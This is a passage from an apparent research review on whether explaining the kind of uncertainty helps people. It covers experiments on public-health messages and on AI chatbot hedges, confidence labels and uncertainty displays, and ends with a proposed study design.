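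The researchers then told everyone that new data had shown a link after all. Participants rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after this news. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, whether or not it had explained why it was uncertain. The experiment gives officials a reason to admit uncertainty and suggests that explaining it does not harm trust.

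This protection is good for the public only if the uncertainty is real. An authority that attached the same warning to every statement might also gain this protection, but its warnings would be useless.

### Uncertainty about a number and about the evidence

Van der Bles and colleagues (2019) distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a fact, a number or a scientific hypothesis, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it. For example, if someone tosses an ordinary coin and covers it, the 50% chance of heads expresses direct uncertainty. If the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, so the 50% figure may not describe it well. This doubt about the figure is indirect uncertainty, and it is hard to put a number on.

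Telling the man with the sore shoulder that "between 60% and 80% of patients recover" would express direct uncertainty, while adding that "the trials were badly run" would express indirect uncertainty. Both are ambiguity in the medical taxonomy, but the second statement means that the true figure may lie outside the range.

Leaving out indirect uncertainty can have serious consequences. Van der Bles and colleagues describe the 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons that the British government used to make the case for war. An official review later found that the dossier had omitted or obscured warnings about the limits of the intelligence behind its judgements. Readers could not tell how weak some of the evidence was.

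In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested ways to express direct uncertainty. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for an unemployment estimate of 1,484,000. Others saw no range but read that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

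| Average rating | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the number | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In this experiment, the range had no significant effect on trust, while the verbal warning reduced trust in the number and, to a lesser extent, in the writers. Across four experiments, though, the range slightly lowered trust in the number (d = −0.15). *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people. Ranges may have slightly reduced trust in the numbers but did not affect trust in their source.

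A vague warning may reduce trust more than a numerical range does because readers can imagine a much larger error than the range allows. But readers seemed to have trouble judging the ranges. In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Without something to compare it with, people may not know whether an error of 71,000 in an unemployment figure is large, and an experiment that measured only trust would not detect this problem.

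### Does it help to give a reason?

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments on indirect uncertainty with 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die (8 in 100 in the first experiment). Some participants also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking.

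Both versions reduced trust in the figure by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with a message that did not mention the quality of the evidence. The difference between the two versions was only 0.05 and could easily be chance. People did not react more negatively to expert disagreement than to a lack of data, although they did in several of the earlier studies of conflicting information. Both groups here read the same estimate with only a short phrase about its quality, whereas people in some of those earlier studies saw two sources give contradictory figures.

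In the third experiment, the researchers also told some people that the quality of the evidence was low or high without saying why. The table shows each message's effect, in standard deviations, compared with no message about quality.

| Message about the quality of the evidence | Trust in the figure | Intended use in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Low, because experts disagree | −0.23 (unclear) | −0.16 (unclear) |
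| Low, because data are lacking | −0.23 (unclear) | −0.21 (unclear) |
| Could be high or low | −0.22 (unclear) | −0.29 |
| High | 0.16 (unclear) | About 0 |
| High, because experts agree | 0.18 (unclear) | About 0 |

The experiment provides no good evidence that giving a reason for low quality helps or harms trust. Only the message without a reason clearly reduced trust, but the three messages about low quality did not differ significantly from one another, and the gaps of about 0.08 between them could be due to chance.

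It gives better evidence for mentioning the quality of the evidence at all. People who read nothing about that quality trusted the figure nearly as much as people who read that the evidence was strong. Leaving out a warning can therefore give people too much confidence in a weak estimate. The fall in trust after a warning is partly desirable, since people should rely less on a figure when the evidence behind it is poor.

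Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, tested reasons in a medical setting. They asked German adults to imagine that they had tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears, and had already tried several treatments. Each participant read one of eight summaries of the evidence for Oroxil, an invented drug, and the researchers analysed data from 1,633 people. Four of the summaries said that the drug's pros and cons were not yet fully known but differed in the explanation:

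| Explanation in the summary | Readers who thought Oroxil possibly helps | Intention to take it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| More research is needed | 53% | 3.30 |
| The company has not published all its studies | 51% | 3.26 |
| Participants had been exposed to loud noise at work, so the results may not apply to others | 57% | 3.26 |
| Few people took part in the studies | 52% | 3.24 |

The researchers had expected readers to doubt the drug most when told about unpublished studies, but the explanation readers were given did not significantly affect how effective they thought the drug was. It did affect how they rated the evidence. Readers told that the studies were small gave it 2.89 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.14 for readers told only that more research was needed. So some readers noticed the weakness in the evidence without changing their view of the drug.

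Combining reasons had no consistent effect either. The share of readers who thought Oroxil possibly helps was 52% with one reason, 56% with two and 47% with three. Only the difference between two and three reasons was statistically significant, and barely so.

Büchter and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people do not distinguish the size of a drug's effect from the quality of the evidence for it. All the summaries included figures on how many people the drug had helped, which may have distracted readers from the warning that followed. The researchers cite a focus group of women with gene variants that raise the risk of breast cancer, who assumed that data in numbers and graphs must be reliable. They also point out that Oroxil had no competitor. A reader choosing between two drugs might pay more attention to which one had the better evidence.

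Readers may also react sensibly without changing the average answer. The participants' exposure to loud noise should worry a factory worker less than an office worker, because he resembles them more. If both react correctly, their answers move in different directions, and the average may show no effect. The trial did not compare readers in this way. *Navigating doubt* (2026), a study of health messages, notes that research comparing sources of uncertainty is limited and that little is known about how the recipient's characteristics change the effects.

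### What readers understood

In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) measured readers' understanding in nearly identical online trials in the United States and Norway. Adults read summaries of a study of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. The summaries described the overall quality of the evidence in everyday language, in standard wording based on GRADE (a system for rating medical evidence), or not at all. Half of the versions also gave a margin of error for the effect. The researchers could therefore test indirect uncertainty (the quality of the evidence) and direct uncertainty (the margin of error) separately and together.

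They asked how sure participants were about the effect of glasses. Given the quality of the evidence, the researchers counted "mixed but more unsure than sure" as the correct answer out of four options. These were the shares who chose it:

| Country and version | Quality not stated | Plain language | GRADE wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, no margin of error | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| US, with margin of error | 21.6% | 27.8% | 21.8% |
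| Norway, no margin of error | 42.5% | 52.6% | 42.3% |
| Norway, with margin of error | 46.5% | 36.7% | 48.0% |

Plain language without a margin of error improved understanding by 16 percentage points in the United States and by 10 points in Norway. Taken alone, the Norwegian result could have been due to chance, but the two trials together showed a clear benefit. The benefit of GRADE wording was uncertain. Even in the best-performing group, nearly half the participants chose a wrong answer.

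Plain language also raised the share of Americans who recognised that researchers did not yet know enough to be sure, from 67% to 89%. In Norway, 81% already recognised this without any statement about quality, and plain language made no difference. Plain language did not help people in either country understand how uncertain the possible harms were. Only 14% of Norwegians and 31% of Americans answered that question correctly.

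The margin of error helped with a different question, although most people who saw it still answered incorrectly. People were asked which statement best matched the information. About 27% of those who saw the margin correctly answered that glasses might reduce the risk a little but might also increase it a little, compared with about 2% of the others.

When Holst and colleagues added the margin to the plain-language version, fewer people gave the correct answer about overall uncertainty, and more said they were "very unsure". The researchers interpret this as a loss of understanding because the evidence now seemed weaker than it was. That interpretation assumes their answer key is right. If a reader learns that glasses might reduce or increase her risk, "very unsure" could reasonably describe her position. But the result shows that someone who has to combine two accounts of uncertainty may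 reach a different conclusion from the one the writer intended.

Changes in people's intentions also did not match changes in their understanding. In Norway, plain language reduced the share of people who would wear or recommend glasses during a surge in cases by 19 percentage points without the margin of error and by 14 points with it. In the United States, the share fell clearly only when the summary gave both the quality of the evidence and the margin of error, by about 21 points with either wording. Neither change was plainly right or wrong, because glasses are cheap and someone might reasonably wear them even if the evidence is weak. Participants also found the plain-language versions somewhat less helpful despite understanding them better, so a writer who chose the version readers liked best could choose one they understood less well.

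The trials have some weaknesses. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the American participants after random assignment, many more than in Norway. The participants did not regularly wear glasses and answered online, with less at stake than a patient choosing a treatment. The trials also varied how the summaries expressed uncertainty but did not compare different reasons for it. They show that wording can affect what people understand, but they did not test whether readers would understand more if they were also told why the evidence was weak.

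### Explaining what the uncertainty means

Telling people why a finding is uncertain may have little effect because they do not know what the reason implies. Someone can understand that a study had few participants without realising that the drug's true effect could be much smaller than the study suggests. Büchter and colleagues therefore recommend that writers consider explaining what a particular uncertainty means.

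A randomised trial tested whether explaining two kinds of uncertainty about drugs affects people's decisions. For some drugs, researchers had measured a surrogate outcome, such as cholesterol, instead of the outcome patients care about, such as heart attacks. Other drugs were so new that rare side effects might not have appeared yet. Explaining what these uncertainties meant changed people's intention to take a drug by 12 and 19 percentage points, whether or not the explanation included advice on what to do. Holst and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that simple explanations help people make decisions that fit the evidence.

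These effects are much larger than the differences between reasons in the tinnitus trial, perhaps because the explanation gives people something to act on. If a drug lowers cholesterol but nobody knows whether it prevents heart attacks, a patient can choose another drug that has been shown to prevent them. But the explanation includes both the kind of uncertainty and its consequence, so its success does not prove that naming the kind alone would have been enough.

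Such explanations are harder to write when the consequence depends on the reader. The writer of a leaflet about Oroxil cannot tell each reader whether a study of people exposed to noise at work applies to them, but a doctor can ask patients where they have worked and explain what the gap in the evidence means for them.

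## Does explaining the kind of uncertainty help people who use AI?

Someone using a chatbot, unlike the reader of a leaflet, can often act on its uncertainty at once by answering a question, opening a source or asking for a search. Explaining why the AI is unsure might therefore help chatbot users more than such explanations help readers of public messages. In experiments, hedges, confidence scores and explanations often changed what AI users trusted and checked, but improved their decisions much less often. Hardly any of these experiments varied the kind of uncertainty.

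### What a plain hedge does

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the AI, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal hedge had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This fits the earlier evidence that people attribute doubt to different sources when it is phrased with "I am" rather than "it is".

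In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges of different strengths by asking people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These hedges gave no reason for the doubt, but they helped because the model's internal confidence predicted its errors fairly well.

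A confidence label can sway people even when it doesn't help them spot errors. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or icons with a confident or doubtful sentence.

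People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so the label influenced ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did. The researchers had attached both levels of confidence to both right and wrong answers, so nobody could use them to spot a mistake. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

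Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users about what a chatbot's "confidence" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but someone who thinks "85% confident" means "already checked" has little reason to verify the answer.

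### When professionals misread the uncertainty

Some users cannot tell how large the uncertainty is, so they do not get as far as misinterpreting its cause. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need and how many staff will be absent. Their participants were 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or assistant managers. One version of the tool showed the uncertainty as a shaded band around each forecast, and an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

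The staff were good at naming the days when they needed to change the shift plan, with an average F1 score of 94%. They scored only 38% for naming the days with the least uncertainty about care needs and 31% for those with the most uncertainty about absences. The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. This fall would be reasonable if they had realised that some forecasts were uncertain, but many had misread the band, and the researchers found no link between confidence and performance.

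A third version added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened. The score for uncertain absences rose to 50%, while the score for care needs fell to 28%. Everyone used this version last, so practice may explain any improvement. A different format might have worked better than a band. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an earlier study of skin cancer screening in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when it showed its uncertainty as a frequency.

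A forecast band also combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If it is wide because the ward recently began admitting a new group of patients, the manager could ask colleagues about those patients. If it is wide because sick leave varies unpredictably, she could arrange on-call cover. The tool did not show why a band was wide, so the study could not test whether knowing the reason would have helped her choose.

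### Explaining that the evidence conflicts

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment, came closer to testing a kind of uncertainty. In it, 208 online workers saw eight claims that a language model had judged true or false, half of them correctly. Participants decided whether to use the model's verdict or do more research, and they could open the two documents each verdict was based on.

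All participants saw the model's certainty as a percentage. The first group also read an explanation of that certainty, which described where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. The second group read an explanation of the verdict, and the third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Conflicting evidence is a form of ambiguity in the medical taxonomy, so we can use the first and third groups to roughly compare describing one kind of uncertainty with giving only a confidence figure.

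| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The three groups made good decisions (using a right verdict or researching a wrong one) 70%, 68% and 69% of the time. The researchers also found no effect on trust in the AI or on people's confidence in their decisions.

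The documents may have made the explanations less necessary. People without an explanation read more of the evidence and decided about equally well, so the explanations may have reduced reading somewhat without improving decisions. Reading less could be risky when an explanation misdescribes a document, although people with explanations did not use significantly more of the wrong verdicts in this experiment.

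Some of the uncertainty explanations were also hard to follow. One was about the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A document denied that a professor had said this. The explanation gave the denial as a reason for the model to be more certain that the claim was false. It then gave the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", from the same sentence, as a reason to be less certain, because they resembled the claim. One participant found some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

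*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes the fact-checking study, distinguishes between whether an explanation makes sense to people, whether it helps them, and whether it reflects how the model reached its result. The windmill explanation might accurately describe a model misled by similar wording. A user would then learn that the model had misread the document, but only if she noticed the mistake herself.

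The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. With about 70 per group, d is 0.47, nearly half a standard deviation. In the experiments on COVID-19 statistics, the difference in trust between two reasons for weak evidence was only 0.05. The fact-checking result therefore counts against a large benefit from this type of explanation, but an effect of the size found for public messages would probably have gone unnoticed.

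### Showing doctors what drives the uncertainty

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to show which parts of a patient's data make a prediction uncertain. It draws on a 1997 theory of decision-making that classifies uncertainty by its issue and its source, two of the dimensions in the medical taxonomy, but here the "source" is an item of data, such as a patient's age or a region of an image.

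The method trains a second program to reconstruct the patient's data from the prediction program's internal summary of it. If the second program reconstructs an item badly, the patient is probably unlike those in the training data. The uncertainty score is

u = Σⱼ wⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|,

where xⱼ is an item of data, x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction and wⱼ is its importance to the prediction. Each item's term in the sum is its share of the uncertainty.

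In one example, the program wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man who smoked had lung cancer. Its uncertainty score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that a yes-or-no entry was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. The method had located the problem, but the oncologist had to work out what kind of uncertainty it was and how to fix it. She could not have determined from the score whether the program needed a more detailed smoking history or more smokers in its training data.

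The researchers then asked five medical experts about nine images of blood cells. For each image, the experts first saw the program's prediction and uncertainty score and rated how far they agreed. At this stage, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. They then saw which parts of the image made the program uncertain, and reported whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

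The explanations tended to raise experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty scores. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low scores. In four responses to those predictions, the expert became more confident because the uncertainty the program reported matched the expert's own doubts.

The study is too small to estimate either effect reliably. It also had no comparison group that looked at the images again without an explanation, so some experts may have changed their minds simply because they had a second look.

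### Borrowing a theory from health communication

U-Lens is the AI tool most closely linked to health communication. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) based it on the Theory of Motivated Information Management, which the communication researchers Walid Afifi and Judith Weiner proposed in 2004. The theory describes how people decide whether to seek information, and researchers have applied it to conversations about sexual health and organ donation.

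A woman might wonder whether her partner has been tested for a sexually transmitted infection. In the interpretation stage, she notices that she is less sure than she wants to be, which may make her anxious. In the evaluation stage, she considers what she might gain or lose by asking, whether she could cope with the answer, and whether her partner would be honest. In the decision stage, she asks, avoids the subject or finds another way to live with the doubt. Like Brashers's theory, this one allows for people who would rather not know.

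Mei and colleagues adapted the stages for someone reading a long answer from a chatbot. Interpretation means finding the part that may be wrong, evaluation means working out why it is doubtful, and decision means choosing whether and how to check it. They give much less attention to anxiety and to whether people want to know, which matter more to a patient reading about her prognosis than to a student checking a biography.

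Before building the system, the researchers watched 12 people read chatbot answers. Participants tended to look up names and dates themselves, but asked the chatbot about vague wording and unfamiliar terms. When they doubted a whole passage, they sometimes asked another model or abandoned the passage, and they ignored some minor doubts. To some extent, then, they already matched their response to the kind of problem without learning any classification.

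U-Lens highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages in the answer, along with statements that may be inconsistent with each other. A list beside the answer ranks these items. For most of them, the score is 1 minus the estimated probability that the text is factually supported, so a claim with a 30% chance of support scores 0.7. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search.

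In the main test, 18 people aged 18 to 26 each checked two chatbot answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw only a label rating each sentence's estimated support as low, medium or high. They had to make exactly five checks per answer.

| Average result | Confidence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
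| Time from choosing a check to saving a judgement | 211 seconds | 159 seconds |
| Checks spent on text without errors | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements | 62.5% | 72.5% (unclear) |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

"Unclear" again means that a difference was not statistically significant. U-Lens made people faster and directed their checks to real errors, but the test did not show that they judged the claims more accurately. The count of needless checks also leaves out errors that nobody checked, so a tool that marked only the five most obvious mistakes could score very well on it.

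U-Lens borrows the stages of a process but not a taxonomy of uncertainty. Its categories describe where a problem is in the text, such as in a single word or the relation between two sentences. A card may flag a place name as possibly wrong without indicating whether sources disagree or the model never learned the fact.

The test also changed several things at once. Compared with the labels, U-Lens marked smaller pieces of text, ranked them, gave reasons and suggested actions. Sixteen of the 18 participants used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first, so these features may account for most of the drop in needless checks. Seventeen said the cards helped them see what was at issue, which suggests the reasons were useful too. The suggested actions probably mattered less, since participants followed the main suggestion in only 43 of 90 checks. Testing a version with the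 same ranking but no reasons would show how much the reasons contributed.

### The costs of more detail

Eight of the 18 participants said that the explanations in U-Lens had too much information or were repetitive. Six worried that moving between marked items interrupted their reading and made the whole answer harder to understand. One said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time searching the unmarked text for problems the system had missed.

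This drawback could be serious in medicine. If a chatbot marks a doubtful recovery rate in its answer about the man's shoulder, he may check that figure and overlook an unmarked error about which exercises are safe. Mei and colleagues also limited the system to factual uncertainty. It does not help with value judgements, so it would not address the personal issues in the medical taxonomy.

A larger experiment tested how precisely an AI should show where it is uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 Americans eight difficult medical questions with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on uncertain words. Participants could open links in the answer or search the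 web before they decided.

| Average result | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 83% to 89% and with its wrong answers from 52% to 57%, so it made the AI more persuasive without helping people tell which answers were right.

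The argument diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. This would be dangerous if the scores were wrong, and language models are often overconfident.

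Another, more positive interpretation of the web search figures is that the diagram may have mainly discouraged searches people did not need. People who saw the diagram searched for 16% of the questions the AI had answered correctly and 34% of those it had got wrong, while people without uncertainty information searched about equally often in both cases. Even so, searching did not make the diagram group more accurate, perhaps because the questions were too hard for people without medical training.

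This experiment varied where the AI marked its uncertainty, not which kind of uncertainty it marked. A score on one argument doesn't show why the AI was uncertain. The displays also differed in form and in how the researchers obtained the scores. Word shading used the model's word probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. Location alone may therefore not explain the differences between groups.

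### Has anyone compared the classifications directly?

None of these experiments compared three groups of AI users, one given the medical categories, one the two-way split and one a single confidence figure. Villavicencio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier experiments on communicating uncertainty had used a single score or a simple phrase, which suggests that such a comparison is rare, though one may exist.

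The clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues responded to two different reasons for uncertainty, but they only said what they would want to see. The fact-checking experiment measured decisions, but it described evidence only as conflicting or agreeing and did not compare this with other reasons for uncertainty, such as missing evidence. Neither study tested whether people could correctly say what was unknown and why. The results on public messages cannot settle whether explaining the kind of uncertainty helps people who use AI, because the readers could not supply a missing fact or ask for a search.

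A direct test could use questions whose uncertainty has a known cause. For the man with the sore shoulder, researchers could remove the scan result from his question and have the chatbot give different groups one of these replies:

| Group | Reply |
|---|---|
| Single figure | "I'm 70% sure physiotherapy will be enough." |
| Two-way split | "I'm 70% sure. The uncertainty is partly epistemic, which means that more information could reduce it." |
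| Medical categories | "I'm 70% sure. Information about your risk is missing, because you haven't told me what your scan showed." |
| Next step only | "I'm 70% sure. What did your scan show?" |

The last group is needed because a reason for uncertainty often implies an action. If people in that group supplied the scan result as often as those who also read the reason, the reason would not have affected their decision, though it might still improve their understanding. In other questions, the uncertainty should have different causes, such as trials that disagree or an outcome that depends on chance, because otherwise the researchers would learn only that people answer a chatbot's questions.

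By the earlier formula, detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 390 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take more than 6,000. The study would need fewer people if it measured which next step they chose, since giving a reason for the uncertainty is likely to affect that choice more than their general trust in the AI.

The researchers would also have to show some users wrong reasons, because language models often misidentify why they are unsure. Suppose 50% of users choose a sensible next step when they see only a confidence figure, 70% do when they read the right reason, and 30% do when they read a wrong one. If the model names the right reason with probability q, the share who choose well is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which exceeds 50% only when q is above 0.5. Compared with showing only the figure, explaining the uncertainty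 would lead 16 more people in every 100 to choose well if the model named the right reason 90% of the time, but 4 fewer if it did so 40% of the time.
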